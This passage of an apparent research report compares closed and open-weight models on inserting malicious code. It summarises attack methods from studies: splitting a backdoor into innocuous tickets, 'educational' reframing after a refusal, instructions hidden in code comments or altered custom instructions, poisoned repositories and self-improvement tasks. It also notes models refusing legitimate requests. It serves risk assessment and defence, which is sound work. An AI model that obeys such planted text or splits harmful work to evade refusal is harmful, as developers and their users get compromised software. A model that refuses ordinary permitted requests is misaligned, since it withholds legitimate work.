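The closed models average 65.9% on the tickets and the open-weight ones 68.1%, which is no real difference. The agents refused twice across all the ticket runs. When given the whole change at once, the Claude models refused 78–89% of the time, while the GPT models mostly wrote a safer version without the flaw, which would not show up in a refusal rate.

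The agents never learned that anyone intended harm, so the ticket results measure how easily someone can deceive them and are weak evidence of their willingness to help an attacker. Steinberg and Gal also kept only about half of roughly 400 candidate attacks, partly by dropping those that worked unreliably, so the rates don't apply to tickets in general. The single requests may also have been blunter than the tickets. Steinberg and Gal describe them as ordinary technical requests, but they quote a refusal in which Claude Opus 4.6 objects that the user "explicitly asks me to introduce a security vulnerability".

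The flaws are also vulnerabilities rather than malicious functions, which probably makes them easier to hide in small tasks. Unlike a missing check, code that steals bank details has to send them somewhere, and at some point a ticket must include the destination.

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also covers malicious functions. Each of its 2,653 tasks gives the agent a series of plausible steps, such as repairing an unfinished file in a project, that it can complete only by doing harm. One of the ten categories is supply-chain attacks, including malicious logic hidden in a program's dependencies. Gemini 3 Flash read the full record of each run and judged whether the agent had carried out the harmful behaviour.

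The researchers ran open-weight models in three agent frameworks, which connect a model to its tools. Overall success rates ranged from 20.4% for Qwen2.5-72B to 82.9% for GLM-4.6, both in Anthropic's Claude Code. For supply-chain attacks alone, the range was 16.3% to 82.7%.

The framework made a large difference for some models. Kimi-K2 carried out 24.6% of the attacks in Claude Code and 71.1% in OpenClaw, an open-source alternative. Its successor, Kimi-K2.5, did better in Claude Code, with 78.3% against 50.0% in OpenClaw. Only three of the six models tested in both frameworks did worse in Claude Code, although Feng and colleagues write that success was consistently lower there. A success rate therefore applies to a particular pairing of model and framework. If a comparison of closed and open-weight models uses a different framework for each, as MOSAIC-Bench partly does, the results may reflect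 differences between the frameworks.

For newer closed models, the evidence comes from their developers. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding requests about as often as Anthropic's other recent models. An outside test of these models on the same tasks given to open-weight models would be more useful.

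None of these benchmarks provides the comparison this report most needs, in which closed and open-weight models are directly asked to add a malicious function to the same clean application. JAWS-Bench tested both groups but started from malware, MOSAIC-Bench tested direct requests only on closed models, and AgentHazard tested no closed models.

### Whether the agent itself lowers refusal

Saha and colleagues report that putting a model in an agent raises its attack success rate 1.6-fold. That figure is the average of seven ratios, one per model, on the 80 requests with giveaway words in the empty workspace. The average success rate rose from 31.4% to 44.8%, or 1.4-fold.

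The rate rose for six of the seven models, but by very different amounts. Llama 3.1 70B went from 53.8% to 60.0%, and Llama 3 8B from 35.0% to 72.5%. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 34.1% to 15.0%. It often asked for clarification, but the test ran without a human to answer. In SWE-Agent, another framework, GPT-4.1 reached 28.8% on the same requests.

The agent logs show one possible reason for the increase. After a model refused, OpenHands would automatically tell it to continue, and the model would then reason that it could write an "educational" version, which grew into a working program. The plain model got no such second prompt, but a person in a chat window could also insist after a refusal. The 1.6-fold rise therefore combines the effect of tools with the effect of persistence.

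*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, tested nine models alone and in an agent on 160 outlines of malicious functions, each with a name and a description of what the code should do. All nine models refused less often in an agent. The average refusal rate fell from 54.9% to 39.2% for the four closed models and from 33.4% to 23.1% for the five open-weight ones. Most of the closed models' drop came from GPT-3.5, which went from 87.5% to 30.6%, while Claude Opus still refused 96.9%. But the comparison has a similar problem, because these agents could also make extra attempts by revising their code after seeing the judge's score.

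RedCode offers only thin evidence for its better-known finding that more capable models write more effective harmful software. Guo and colleagues compared each model's score on ordinary programming problems with the quality of its malicious code, and found a correlation of 0.448. With nine models, a correlation that size could easily be chance. The quality score also counts refusals as zero, so it mixes skill with willingness, and Claude Opus scored 3.1% despite being strong at programming. Among the agents, the open-weight DeepSeek-Coder (79.4%) and the small Mistral-7B (75.3%) both scored higher than GPT-4o (72.5%). Antivirus engines did flag more of GPT-4's programs than any other model's, but only 5.6% of them.

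The often-quoted figure of 19 agents comes from a separate part of RedCode, which asked agents to run risky code, for example to delete a system file, and then used scripts to check whether the file was gone. Agents refused more often when given the code itself than when given a plain English description of it. So presenting a request as code does not always make a model more likely to comply. It may do so when the code makes the request look like routine work, but may make refusal more likely when the code makes the danger explicit.

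The cleanest evidence on tools comes from Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They gave eight open-weight models the same harmful tasks under conditions that moved step by step from chat to tool use. These are the averages of the refusal rates they published:

| Condition | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Chat without tools | 92% |
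| Instructions for an agent, but no tools | 94% |
| Tools available, but the model must answer in prose | 69% |
| Tools available, and the model must use them | 53% |

Telling a model that it was an agent had little effect on how often it refused. Making the tools available lowered refusal even when the model was told not to use them. The total drop ranged from 15.5 percentage points for Gemma 4 12B to 84.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, although both had refused about 94% of the requests in chat. A high refusal rate in chat is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will behave with tools.

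Rodríguez and colleagues then examined the models' activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes while it reads a request. Harmful requests tend to produce a different pattern of activations from harmless ones. The researchers measured how well this pattern separates the two, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.81 to 0.95 in chat and from 0.74 to 0.92 with tools, so most of the information about harm was still present with tools. But the models refused with tools only when a request's internal harm score was considerably higher than the score at which they refused in chat.

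The gap was largest for requests that the models registered as mildly harmful. A malicious insertion described in neutral terms might well fall in that range, but the tasks were not specifically about code, so this needs testing. The researchers scored chat answers with an LLM judge but scored tool use by looking for particular commands, and this difference in method could account for part of the gap. They tested no closed models and switched off extended reasoning where they could.

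Running a model as an agent doesn't make it worse at everything. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares direct prompts with several agent designs on general safety tests. On a truthfulness test, models gave 83.5% truthful answers when prompted directly, 84.4% in a simple agent and 87.6% in a team of agents, but only 64.2% in a design that divides the material into pieces and combines the results.

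### Small steps and missing context

Dividing work into pieces could make agents less likely to refuse because no single piece reveals the purpose. Steinberg and Gal tested this by letting agents remember all three tickets. The success rate fell by 22.6 points for GPT-5.3, 15.4 for Sonnet 4.6, 10.4 for Opus 4.6 and 2.0 for GPT-5.4. It barely changed for the Gemini and Kimi models. Steinberg and Gal conclude that memory closes about half of the gap between the tickets and the single request, but in their figures for the four models given both tests, it closes between 4% and 35%. Forgetting is part of the problem, but most of these agents failed to connect the steps even when they could see them all.

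One possible explanation, from Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) in *ASTRA*, is that a model may know which steps make up an attack and still fail to recognise the attack from those steps. ASTRA is an automated system that searches for weaknesses in AI coding assistants, partly by breaking malicious behaviour into harmless-looking operations. In a competition against five anonymous assistants with added defences, it got prohibited details about cyberattacks in more than 70% of attempts, and vulnerable code in response to ordinary requests in more than 50%. Its success rate against one assistant rose from 22% to over 90% between rounds, but the researchers had changed several things at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of small steps. ASTRA also didn't test agents editing an existing codebase, and because the assistants were anonymous, the results can't be used to compare closed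 and open-weight models.

Closed models can fail completely under such conditions. In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested four closed models in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. In direct chat, 8 of 816 harmful requests succeeded, but all 816 succeeded within a longer programming session. Only 78 of the 204 different requests concerned software, and the researchers assessed the answers by reading them. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026), which examined commands that agents actually ran, also reports that agents accepted unsafe operations more readily as part of a seemingly legitimate engineering task.

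If models can still detect harm but don't act on it, reminding them to check should help. Saha and colleagues tested this on the multi-file projects by telling the models to inspect both the request and the workspace for possible harm before starting. Compliance fell by 19 to 43 percentage points for four of the five models, including the closed GPT-4.1 and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1, but hardly changed for Qwen3-235B.

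## Whether the inserted code works and escapes notice

A model that agrees to insert malicious code may still write code that fails or that the first reviewer spots. In one 2025 test of skill, some models readily helped with attacks but couldn't write one that worked. By late 2026, the best closed models could break into real software, and the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind. There is much less evidence on whether anyone notices the code, which is the last factor in the formula.

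### Adding flaws to secure code

Some of the best evidence of the models' skill comes from research meant to help defenders. Software that detects vulnerabilities has to learn from examples, and good examples are scarce. In *Exploring and Improving Real-World Vulnerability Data Generation via Prompting Large Language Models* (ICSE 2026, a software engineering conference), Yi, Nong and colleagues had seven models make new examples by adding flaws to secure code. Half of the 1,000 samples were synthetic C programs averaging 32 lines. The other half came from real projects and averaged 86 lines.

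An insertion counted as a success if the modified code was vulnerable and still did its original job. Three of the researchers independently read and judged every result, then settled their disagreements. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.68 to 0.91 depending on the model, which is good agreement. Reading the code is still weaker evidence than a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), which MOSAIC-Bench required.

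The models received either a plain instruction or a more elaborate prompt with examples. The "guided" prompt in this table also explained how each example worked.

| Model | Synthetic code, guided | Real code, plain | Real code, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (closed) | 93% | 71% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 94% | 71% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (open-weight) | 93% | 72% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B (open-weight) | 89% | 62% | 78% |
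| Llama 3 70B (open-weight) | 76% | 54% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 32B (open-weight) | 88% | 46% | 68% |
| CodeLlama 34B (open-weight) | 56% | 20% | 68% |

The paper's abstract gives top success rates of 93% on synthetic code, slightly below Claude's actual 94%, and 88% on real code. On real code, the closed models outperformed the open-weight ones by an average of 20 percentage points with the plain prompt and 10 with the guided one. DeepSeek-R1 matched GPT-4o with both prompts. Two older tools built to insert vulnerabilities had success rates of only 20% and 28% on the same real code.

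With the plain prompt, an average of 23% of the results on real code were vulnerable but no longer did their original job. The guided prompt cut this to 9%. The difference matters to an attacker because people investigate software that suddenly stops working. In other failures, the model's answer described an added flaw, but the code was unchanged. An LLM judge that relied on the model's explanation could easily score such an answer as a success.

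Yi and colleagues also report that success varied a lot by type of flaw. According to them, models did well when a small local edit was enough, as with an integer overflow, where a calculation produces a number too large for its storage space. The models did worse on flaws that depend on how a program manages memory over time, such as when it keeps using memory it has already released.

The figures for the second group can't be right. With the guided prompt, five models supposedly had a success rate of zero on two of the five types of flaw in real code. Those two types made up 40% of the samples, so none of the five models could have scored above 60% overall, yet they scored between 68% and 88%. The other two models had no such zeros, and their success rates in real code barely varied between types, at 85–90% for GPT-4o and 80–85% for Claude.

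The study doesn't measure how willing the models would be to help an attacker. The plain prompt presented the task as an educational exercise, much like the jailbreak in CySecBench, and the researchers chose models partly for their ability to follow instructions. They sorted the results by whether the code was vulnerable and whether it still worked, and had no category for refusals. The success rates are therefore close to the chance that code works once a model has complied. A model with a high rate could still refuse every openly malicious request.

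Planting a flaw also tests only part of what inserting a malicious function requires. A flaw can be as small as a missing check, whereas a malicious function has to find the right data and do something harmful with it without disrupting the rest of the program. That is probably harder in a large application than in 86 lines of code. The models also did not have to hide their changes, because the prompts asked them to point out and explain them. One published sample contains a comment naming the flaw that GPT-4o claimed to have added.

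### Willing models that couldn't write an exploit

An attacker who plants a flaw also needs a working exploit to take advantage of it. Jin, Fu and Li (2025), in *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, tested whether models would write exploits and whether those exploits would work. They used five programs with known vulnerabilities from a set of university security exercises. Because the models' training data might have included the solutions, the researchers also made versions of the programs with meaningless variable and function names.

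GPT-4o played the attacker, reading each answer from the model under test and asking for improvements for up to 15 rounds. The cooperation rate is the average share of replies in which the model complied with the request.

| Model | Cooperation rate | Working exploits, altered programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (closed) | 97% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini (closed) | 96% | 0 of 5 |
| Dolphin Phi 2.7B (open-weight, uncensored) | 95% | 0 of 5 |
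| Dolphin Mistral 7B (open-weight, uncensored) | 93% | 0 of 5 |
| Llama 3 8B (open-weight) | 27% | 0 of 5 |

The abstract names GPT-4 and GPT-4o as the highly cooperative models, but the OpenAI models in the experiment were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They cooperated about as readily as two open-weight models with little or no refusal training, while Llama 3, an ordinary open-weight model, resisted most. Neither GPT-4o nor Llama 3 produced anything that worked on the altered programs, although GPT-4o complied more than three times as often. Compliance alone would therefore overstate the difference in danger between them.

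Five programs is a small sample, though. A model with a 45% chance of success on each would still fail all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 5%). GPT-4o typically made only one or two errors per attempt, which a skilled attacker might have corrected. The result is therefore better evidence of what a beginner could do with these models than of what an expert could do. The study tested only very small open-weight models, so it can't show how the best open-weight models compared with GPT-4o.

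Jin and colleagues report that some models may have produced working exploits for two of the original programs, but none did after the names in the code were changed. Dolphin Mistral did best on the originals and made far more mistakes on the altered versions, perhaps because it had memorised the exercises or relied on descriptive names to understand the code.

### Skill in 2026

Current models can handle much harder tasks than those exercises. The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that this closed model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real, up-to-date software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown vulnerability in a widely used database system and wrote an exploit that ran its own code on the server. Neither model solved any of the hardest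 challenges.

Irregular also runs CyScenarioBench, a test of long, multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on it, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GPT-6 Astra averages 59%.

Open-weight models have also improved quickly, but they started further behind. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model had to develop an exploit, ideally one that let an attacker run any code. Kimi K3 never produced an exploit of that kind,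 while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

Kimi K3 was less far behind in a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and all 32 in one of ten attempts. The top American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers switched off the closed models' filters, so these figures measure skill, and the public would have got less help from those models.

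By autumn, an open-weight model could write full exploits too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could build them from start to finish without human help. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but a test by the research group Epoch AI supports their finding. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

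Writing an exploit is much easier when a published fix shows where the flaw is, and someone who planted a flaw also knows where it is. The Firefox result is therefore a better guide to the danger of planted flaws than a test in which the model must first find one. In about a year and a half, the evidence went from no working exploits for altered classroom exercises to working exploits for a major browser, written by a model anyone can download.

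### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers usually express the difference between closed and open-weight models as a lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

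The lower figure comes from 70 short security tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the two models about equal in cyber skill. The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer of these tests. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

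Later estimates are similar. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an index that Epoch AI compiles. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well as a closed model from June.

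Closed models can be much more capable than open-weight models even when the lag between them is short. In July, when AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 exploits, while the leading closed models completed about half. The closed models had made an unusually large jump in April, which open-weight models had not yet matched. Defenders can use the lag to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare, but it doesn't measure the difference in ability.

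These tests are about attacking systems, but inserting a malicious function is mostly ordinary programming. Open-weight models' lag in general ability may therefore be more relevant, and it appears shorter. Epoch AI put it at an average of four months for the first part of 2026, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. If general ability is the more relevant measure, an attacker who chooses an open-weight model gives up only a few months of progress.

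That attacker may also save money. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek's model was noticeably less capable, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude. Repeated attempts help when the attacker can check the results privately, for example by testing code before inserting it.

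### What automated detection catches

Malicious code that works can do damage before anyone finds it, so the speed of detection matters too. On March 31, 2026, attackers added code that stole cloud credentials to litellm, a popular Python package. The attack affected an estimated 40,000 downloads, according to *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026). A user study in which developers missed planted flaws shows that human reviewers are an unreliable safeguard, so much of the protection depends on automated detection.

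Traditional scanners often work for only one programming language and struggle with new variations of known attacks. Language models can read unfamiliar code, so Ryan and colleagues tested how well 13 models, 12 of them open-weight, recognised malicious packages from PyPI. They gave each model one file from each of 10 malicious and 93 safe packages, and varied the prompts and settings.

The models missed few malicious files but raised many false alarms. In 51% of the combinations of model, prompt and setting, most alarms were false. GPT-4.1, the only closed model, averaged 0.99 on a score that accounts for both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Llama 3.3 had the highest average among the open-weight models, at 0.70, although three open-weight models reached a perfect score with their best settings. These differences are imprecise because the test included only ten malicious files.

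False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, because malicious packages are rarer on PyPI than in the test. Ryan and colleagues estimate that there are about 73 safe packages for every malicious one. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malicious packages and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. With ten safe packages for every malicious one, about two thirds of its alarms are correct:

0.95 / (0.95 + 10 × 0.05) ≈ 66%

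With 73, only about a fifth are:

0.95 / (0.95 + 73 × 0.05) ≈ 21%

A team that has to check four false alarms for every real one may start ignoring them.

The researchers also asked the models which lines made each of 370 malicious packages harmful, and the models missed much more on this task. They overlooked 29% of the cases in which a package ran system commands, which are easy to recognise from the code alone, but 77% of the triggers that make malicious code wait for a condition and 88% of the harmless-looking features that served as decoys. Ryan and colleagues explain that if code does what its documentation promises, a model can't distinguish a legitimate feature from an attack.

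That suggests malicious insertions would be hard to detect, because they sit inside software with a legitimate purpose. The packages in the study were also very small. Half of the malicious ones had 36 lines or fewer, and the models did worse on longer code.

One remedy is to show the model less code. When Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALTOTAL*, gave a model whole malicious projects, a quarter were too long for it to read. After they cut each project down by hand to the relevant lines, the model could read them all and missed only 0.5%. Their tool, MalTotal, automates this by finding operations that an attacker would need, such as running commands or sending data over a network, tracing the code that leads to each one, and asking a model to judge only that code.

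MalTotal averaged 93.1% across five programming languages on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. It also scanned 120,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for $338 in total and found 564 previously unknown malicious ones.

This method should suit malicious functions better than planted vulnerabilities, which may involve no suspicious operation for the tool to start from.

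Yi and colleagues show that ordinary flaws can be hard to locate. They gave the models 310 real vulnerable functions, averaging 142 lines, and asked for the vulnerable lines. GPT-4o did best, but its ten most likely guesses included the right line only 27.4% of the time. The same model had successfully added flaws to 88% of the real code samples. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because adding a flaw anywhere in a program is easier than finding a particular one, but they suggest that attackers had the advantage with that generation of models.

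Defenders can also benefit from the planted flaws. When Yi and colleagues added GPT-4o's examples to a specialised detector's training data, the detector's top ten results included the flawed line in 67.5% of cases, up from 57.0%.

None of these detection results measures how often AI-written insertions escape notice. Ryan and colleagues used packages that attackers had published, and Zhao and colleagues took the samples for their first experiment from existing collections of malicious code. AI-written insertions might be harder to detect if a model matches them to the surrounding code's style, or easier if models keep producing similar code.

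Yi and colleagues came close to measuring this. They ran the flaws GPT-4o had planted through CodeQL, a widely used scanner, and kept only the flagged samples for training data. In describing this step, they don't report how many samples went unflagged. Even with that number, someone would have had to check the unflagged samples by hand, because some would have been failed insertions rather than flaws the scanner missed.

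The other evidence is indirect, but it suggests that newer models may not be much better at avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's short evasion tasks, compared with 51% for its predecessor, although its success rate on the real-system challenges was more than twice as high.

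## Malicious code inserted without the developer's knowledge

A developer can ask for something harmless and still end up with malicious code. An attacker may have planted instructions or code in the material that the model reads, poisoned the documents or tasks it learns from, or altered the model before the developer downloaded it. The model's refusal rate is a poor guide to the danger in these cases because nobody makes a harmful request that it could refuse.

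A willing model complies with a plainly harmful request. A deceived model does harm because it treats an attacker's text as its user's instructions, or because it fails to identify what a piece of code will do. A model that refuses a plainly harmful request can still be deceived. In *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, refused a direct request for code that would let users' input change administrator settings, but wrote the code when the same request appeared as a comment in an unfinished program.

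That is only one example, but the explanation is plausible. A model receives the developer's request, the open files and any pasted documentation as one stretch of text, with no reliable sign of who wrote which part. Training it to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it to tell these sources apart.

### Planted instructions

The highest success rate for a planted instruction comes from *The security paradox of local LLMs* (Migdal, 2025), a study by the software firm Quesma. Migdal tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The prompt asked for a web server with an extra feature that was actually a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to run commands on the server. The best version of the prompt worked in 95% of 100 attempts, and other versions worked in 86% of 800. A different attack, which aimed to run an outsider's code on the developer's computer, succeeded 43.5% of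 the time.

The 86% is the better estimate, because the 95% comes from whichever prompt did best. Migdal mentions testing only one closed model, GPT-5, in a few spot checks without published numbers. GPT-5 seemed to resist the first attack, and the second worked on it less often than on gpt-oss-20b. But GPT-5 is far more capable, so even a full comparison couldn't have shown whether open weights caused the difference. The published prompts contain the disguised malicious request with no document around it, so they test only how the model responds to that request, which is the last step of a real attack.

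Munir and colleagues gave ten open-weight models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, 700 unfinished pieces of a web application. Each piece contained a comment with an instruction to write something insecure. Depending on the model, between 77.4% and 92.3% of the completed programs contained a vulnerability of at least medium severity. When the same models did 700 ordinary programming tasks without such comments, the share was between 1.7% and 5.1%.

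The ordinary tasks are a useful baseline for everyday work but a poor control for measuring the effect of the comments. In every attack task, the program passed a user's input to an operation where a mistake is dangerous, while most of the ordinary tasks offered little opportunity for a vulnerability. The difference between the two sets therefore reflects both the comments and the tasks, as Munir and colleagues acknowledge. A better control would have used the same unfinished programs and changed only the comments. Sun and colleagues found that insecure surrounding code can have a large effect even without a planted instruction.

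The prompt also instructed the models to complete whatever the comments marked, so obeying the comment was the assigned task. In a real attack, the developer would ask for something else, and the model might never act on a comment in an imported file. The study shows that these models will write insecure code when a comment calls for it, but not how often an outsider's comment would succeed.

The scoring probably matters less. One of the five automated flaw detectors searched for patterns typical of the flaws that the comments requested. Without it, the rates fell to between about 46% and 79%, still far above the baseline.

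Ordinary instruction training gave almost no protection. Four of the ten models were base models, trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. They averaged 86.5%, compared with 84.5% for the six instruction-tuned models. In three pairs with the same base, the tuned version did better by 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points. None of the ten was a large model with extensive safety training, and none was closed.

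### Whether developers notice

Unlike these two studies, *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gave developers a chance to catch the flaw. Its 21 volunteers, most of them graduate students with security training, each used ChatGPT for two short programming tasks while an attack was under way.

For eight of the participants, the researchers had changed ChatGPT's Custom Instructions, a setting that adds a user's standing preferences to every prompt. An attacker with access to a user's account could do the same, and as of June 2025 the user would have received no alert. Seven of the eight handed in code with both planted flaws.

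The other 13 participants had a malicious browser extension. It left ChatGPT's answer unchanged on the screen, but when participants pressed the copy button, it substituted code from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model that the researchers had told to write flawed code. Ten of them submitted code with both flaws. This result is evidence only about the participants, since the flawed code never came from ChatGPT.

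These are rare measurements of how often harmful code goes unnoticed, but the samples are so small that the true share in either group could plausibly be anywhere from about half to more than 90%. The participants worked alone, without the colleagues and automated checks that might catch a flaw at a company. Still, they had unlimited time and more security training than many programmers, and only two of the 21 reported anything odd. One of those two handed in flawed code anyway, and the other blamed text left on the clipboard.

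Participants who said they had considered that ChatGPT's code might be malicious missed fewer flaws (a correlation of −0.44). But the researchers tested about nine such factors, so one correlation this strong could be due to chance.

The Custom Instructions attack also shows that the same model can insert one flaw when openly told to and another only when deceived. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in these tests, weakened a program's encryption when the altered settings plainly told it to. When they plainly told it to allow SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database through an ordinary web form, it wrote safe code instead. It added the flaw only after Ryu and colleagues disguised it as a safety check.

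### The same poisoned projects on closed and open-weight models

An attacker can also plant the malicious code itself and wait for a coding agent to run it. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that hides such code in real software projects. The code is meant to steal data, delete files, replace security settings or install a backdoor. The system gives the project to an agent with a routine task, uses software to check whether the harm actually occurs, and changes the disguise if the agent notices.

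The researchers made 536 attempts against four agents, each with its own model, and 384 produced a working attack. The full system, which revises the disguise and chooses the location, stole data from DeepSeek's agent in 76.5% of projects, compared with 2.9% for a single attempt in a random location. A test that uses a fixed set of attacks could therefore make an agent look much safer than it would be against a persistent attacker.

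They then ran the 384 working attacks on other models, which allows the fairest comparison of closed and open-weight models in this area. The table covers five models, all run in the OpenClaw agent framework. It leaves out the 96 attacks developed in OpenClaw because they had already succeeded against GLM-5.2. The rates are calculated from the published results for the other 288.

| Model | Attacks that worked |
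|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 28.5% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (open-weight) | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 54.5% |

The best open-weight model resisted the attacks about as well as Claude, and GPT-5.6 Luna resisted them as poorly as the weakest open-weight model. In OpenAI's Codex software, 64.3% of all 384 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra and 63.5% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer and version of the model evidently mattered more here than whether its weights were public. Z.ai roughly halved the attacks' success rate between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

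About a third of the 288 attacks had been developed against each of V4-Flash, Luna and Opus 4.8 in other software. However, leaving out the attacks developed against a model changes that model's rate by less than six percentage points.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) found a similar split among closed models. Attacks hidden in a project succeeded most often against GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in Codex and least often against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Agents were most vulnerable, and raised the fewest alarms, when the user only asked them to run the project's tests. The models ran in different frameworks, which could explain part of the gap, but Yang and colleagues suggest that it explains little. In their tests, changing the model within the same framework moved the average success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the framework for the same model moved it by at most 9.1. Changing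 the framework had a much larger effect on some models in AgentHazard.

An attack that works once is less likely to work again than these averages suggest. Of the 88 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, only 29 worked on the same model in OpenClaw. Some of the other 59 probably depended on details of Claude Code. Others may have succeeded by luck, since the same model can respond differently each time and the researchers kept any attack that worked.

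### Scam links learned in training

In November 2024, a ChatGPT user asked for a script to trade cryptocurrency. The script sent the user's private wallet key to a scam website, and thieves took about $2,500 within 30 minutes. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) report in *Scam2Prompt* that scammers had spread documentation for the site across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other platforms that programmers trust. They argue that models train on such pages and later repeat the links.

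To measure how often AI models put malicious links in code, researchers had language models write ordinary programming requests on the subjects of known scam websites. Four models each answered about 265,000 of these requests, and 4.2% of the resulting programs contained a malicious link. The closed models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini included one slightly more often (4.4%) than the open-weight models Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 (3.9%).

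The researchers then selected 1,377 requests that had drawn malicious links from all four models and gave them to seven newer ones. An earlier version of this benchmark, which Young and Moody describe, had 1,559 requests and produced rates of 12.7% to 43.8%. These are the current figures:

| Model | Malicious link, all requests | Malicious link, completed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 12.9% | 22.3% |
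| GPT-5 (closed) | 22.0% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (closed) | 34.3% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (closed) | 43.4% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 44.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder (open-weight) | 45.6% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 47.3% | 47.9% |

A programmer's everyday risk is far lower than this, because the researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble. Even the 4.2% rate is probably too high for ordinary work, since every request was based on the subject matter of a scam site. About a quarter of the 1,377 requests also named a scam site, but leaving those out changes each rate by less than two percentage points.

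The two open-weight models did worst, though two of the closed models were within four points of them. Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead comes from filtering, which blocked 40.2% of the requests, all of which a legitimate programmer might make. On the requests that each model completed, it did about as well as GPT-5. The study is weak evidence of a general gap between open-weight and closed models, because this comparison includes only two open-weight models and the first round showed a small difference in the other direction.

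General safety filters caught few of these programs. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged none of the roughly 3,450 malicious programs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. Chen and colleagues recommend checking every link in the code against a database of known scam sites before the user sees the code. None of the services they tested appeared to do this.

### Poisoned tasks for agents that rewrite themselves

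Some experimental coding agents try a set of tasks, examine their failures and then rewrite their own tools or instructions to score higher, without changing the underlying model. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether an attacker who supplied the tasks could make such an agent later write vulnerable code for someone else.

Their main experiment involved the certificate that a website presents to prove its identity. A program that doesn't check this certificate may send data to an impostor. In the poisoned tasks, the test servers had certificates that the program couldn't verify, so a solution passed only if it skipped the check. After several rounds of self-improvement, the agents received ten ordinary tasks, three times each, with no reason to skip the check.

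| Self-modifying system | Model | Solutions that skipped the check |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 0 of 60 |
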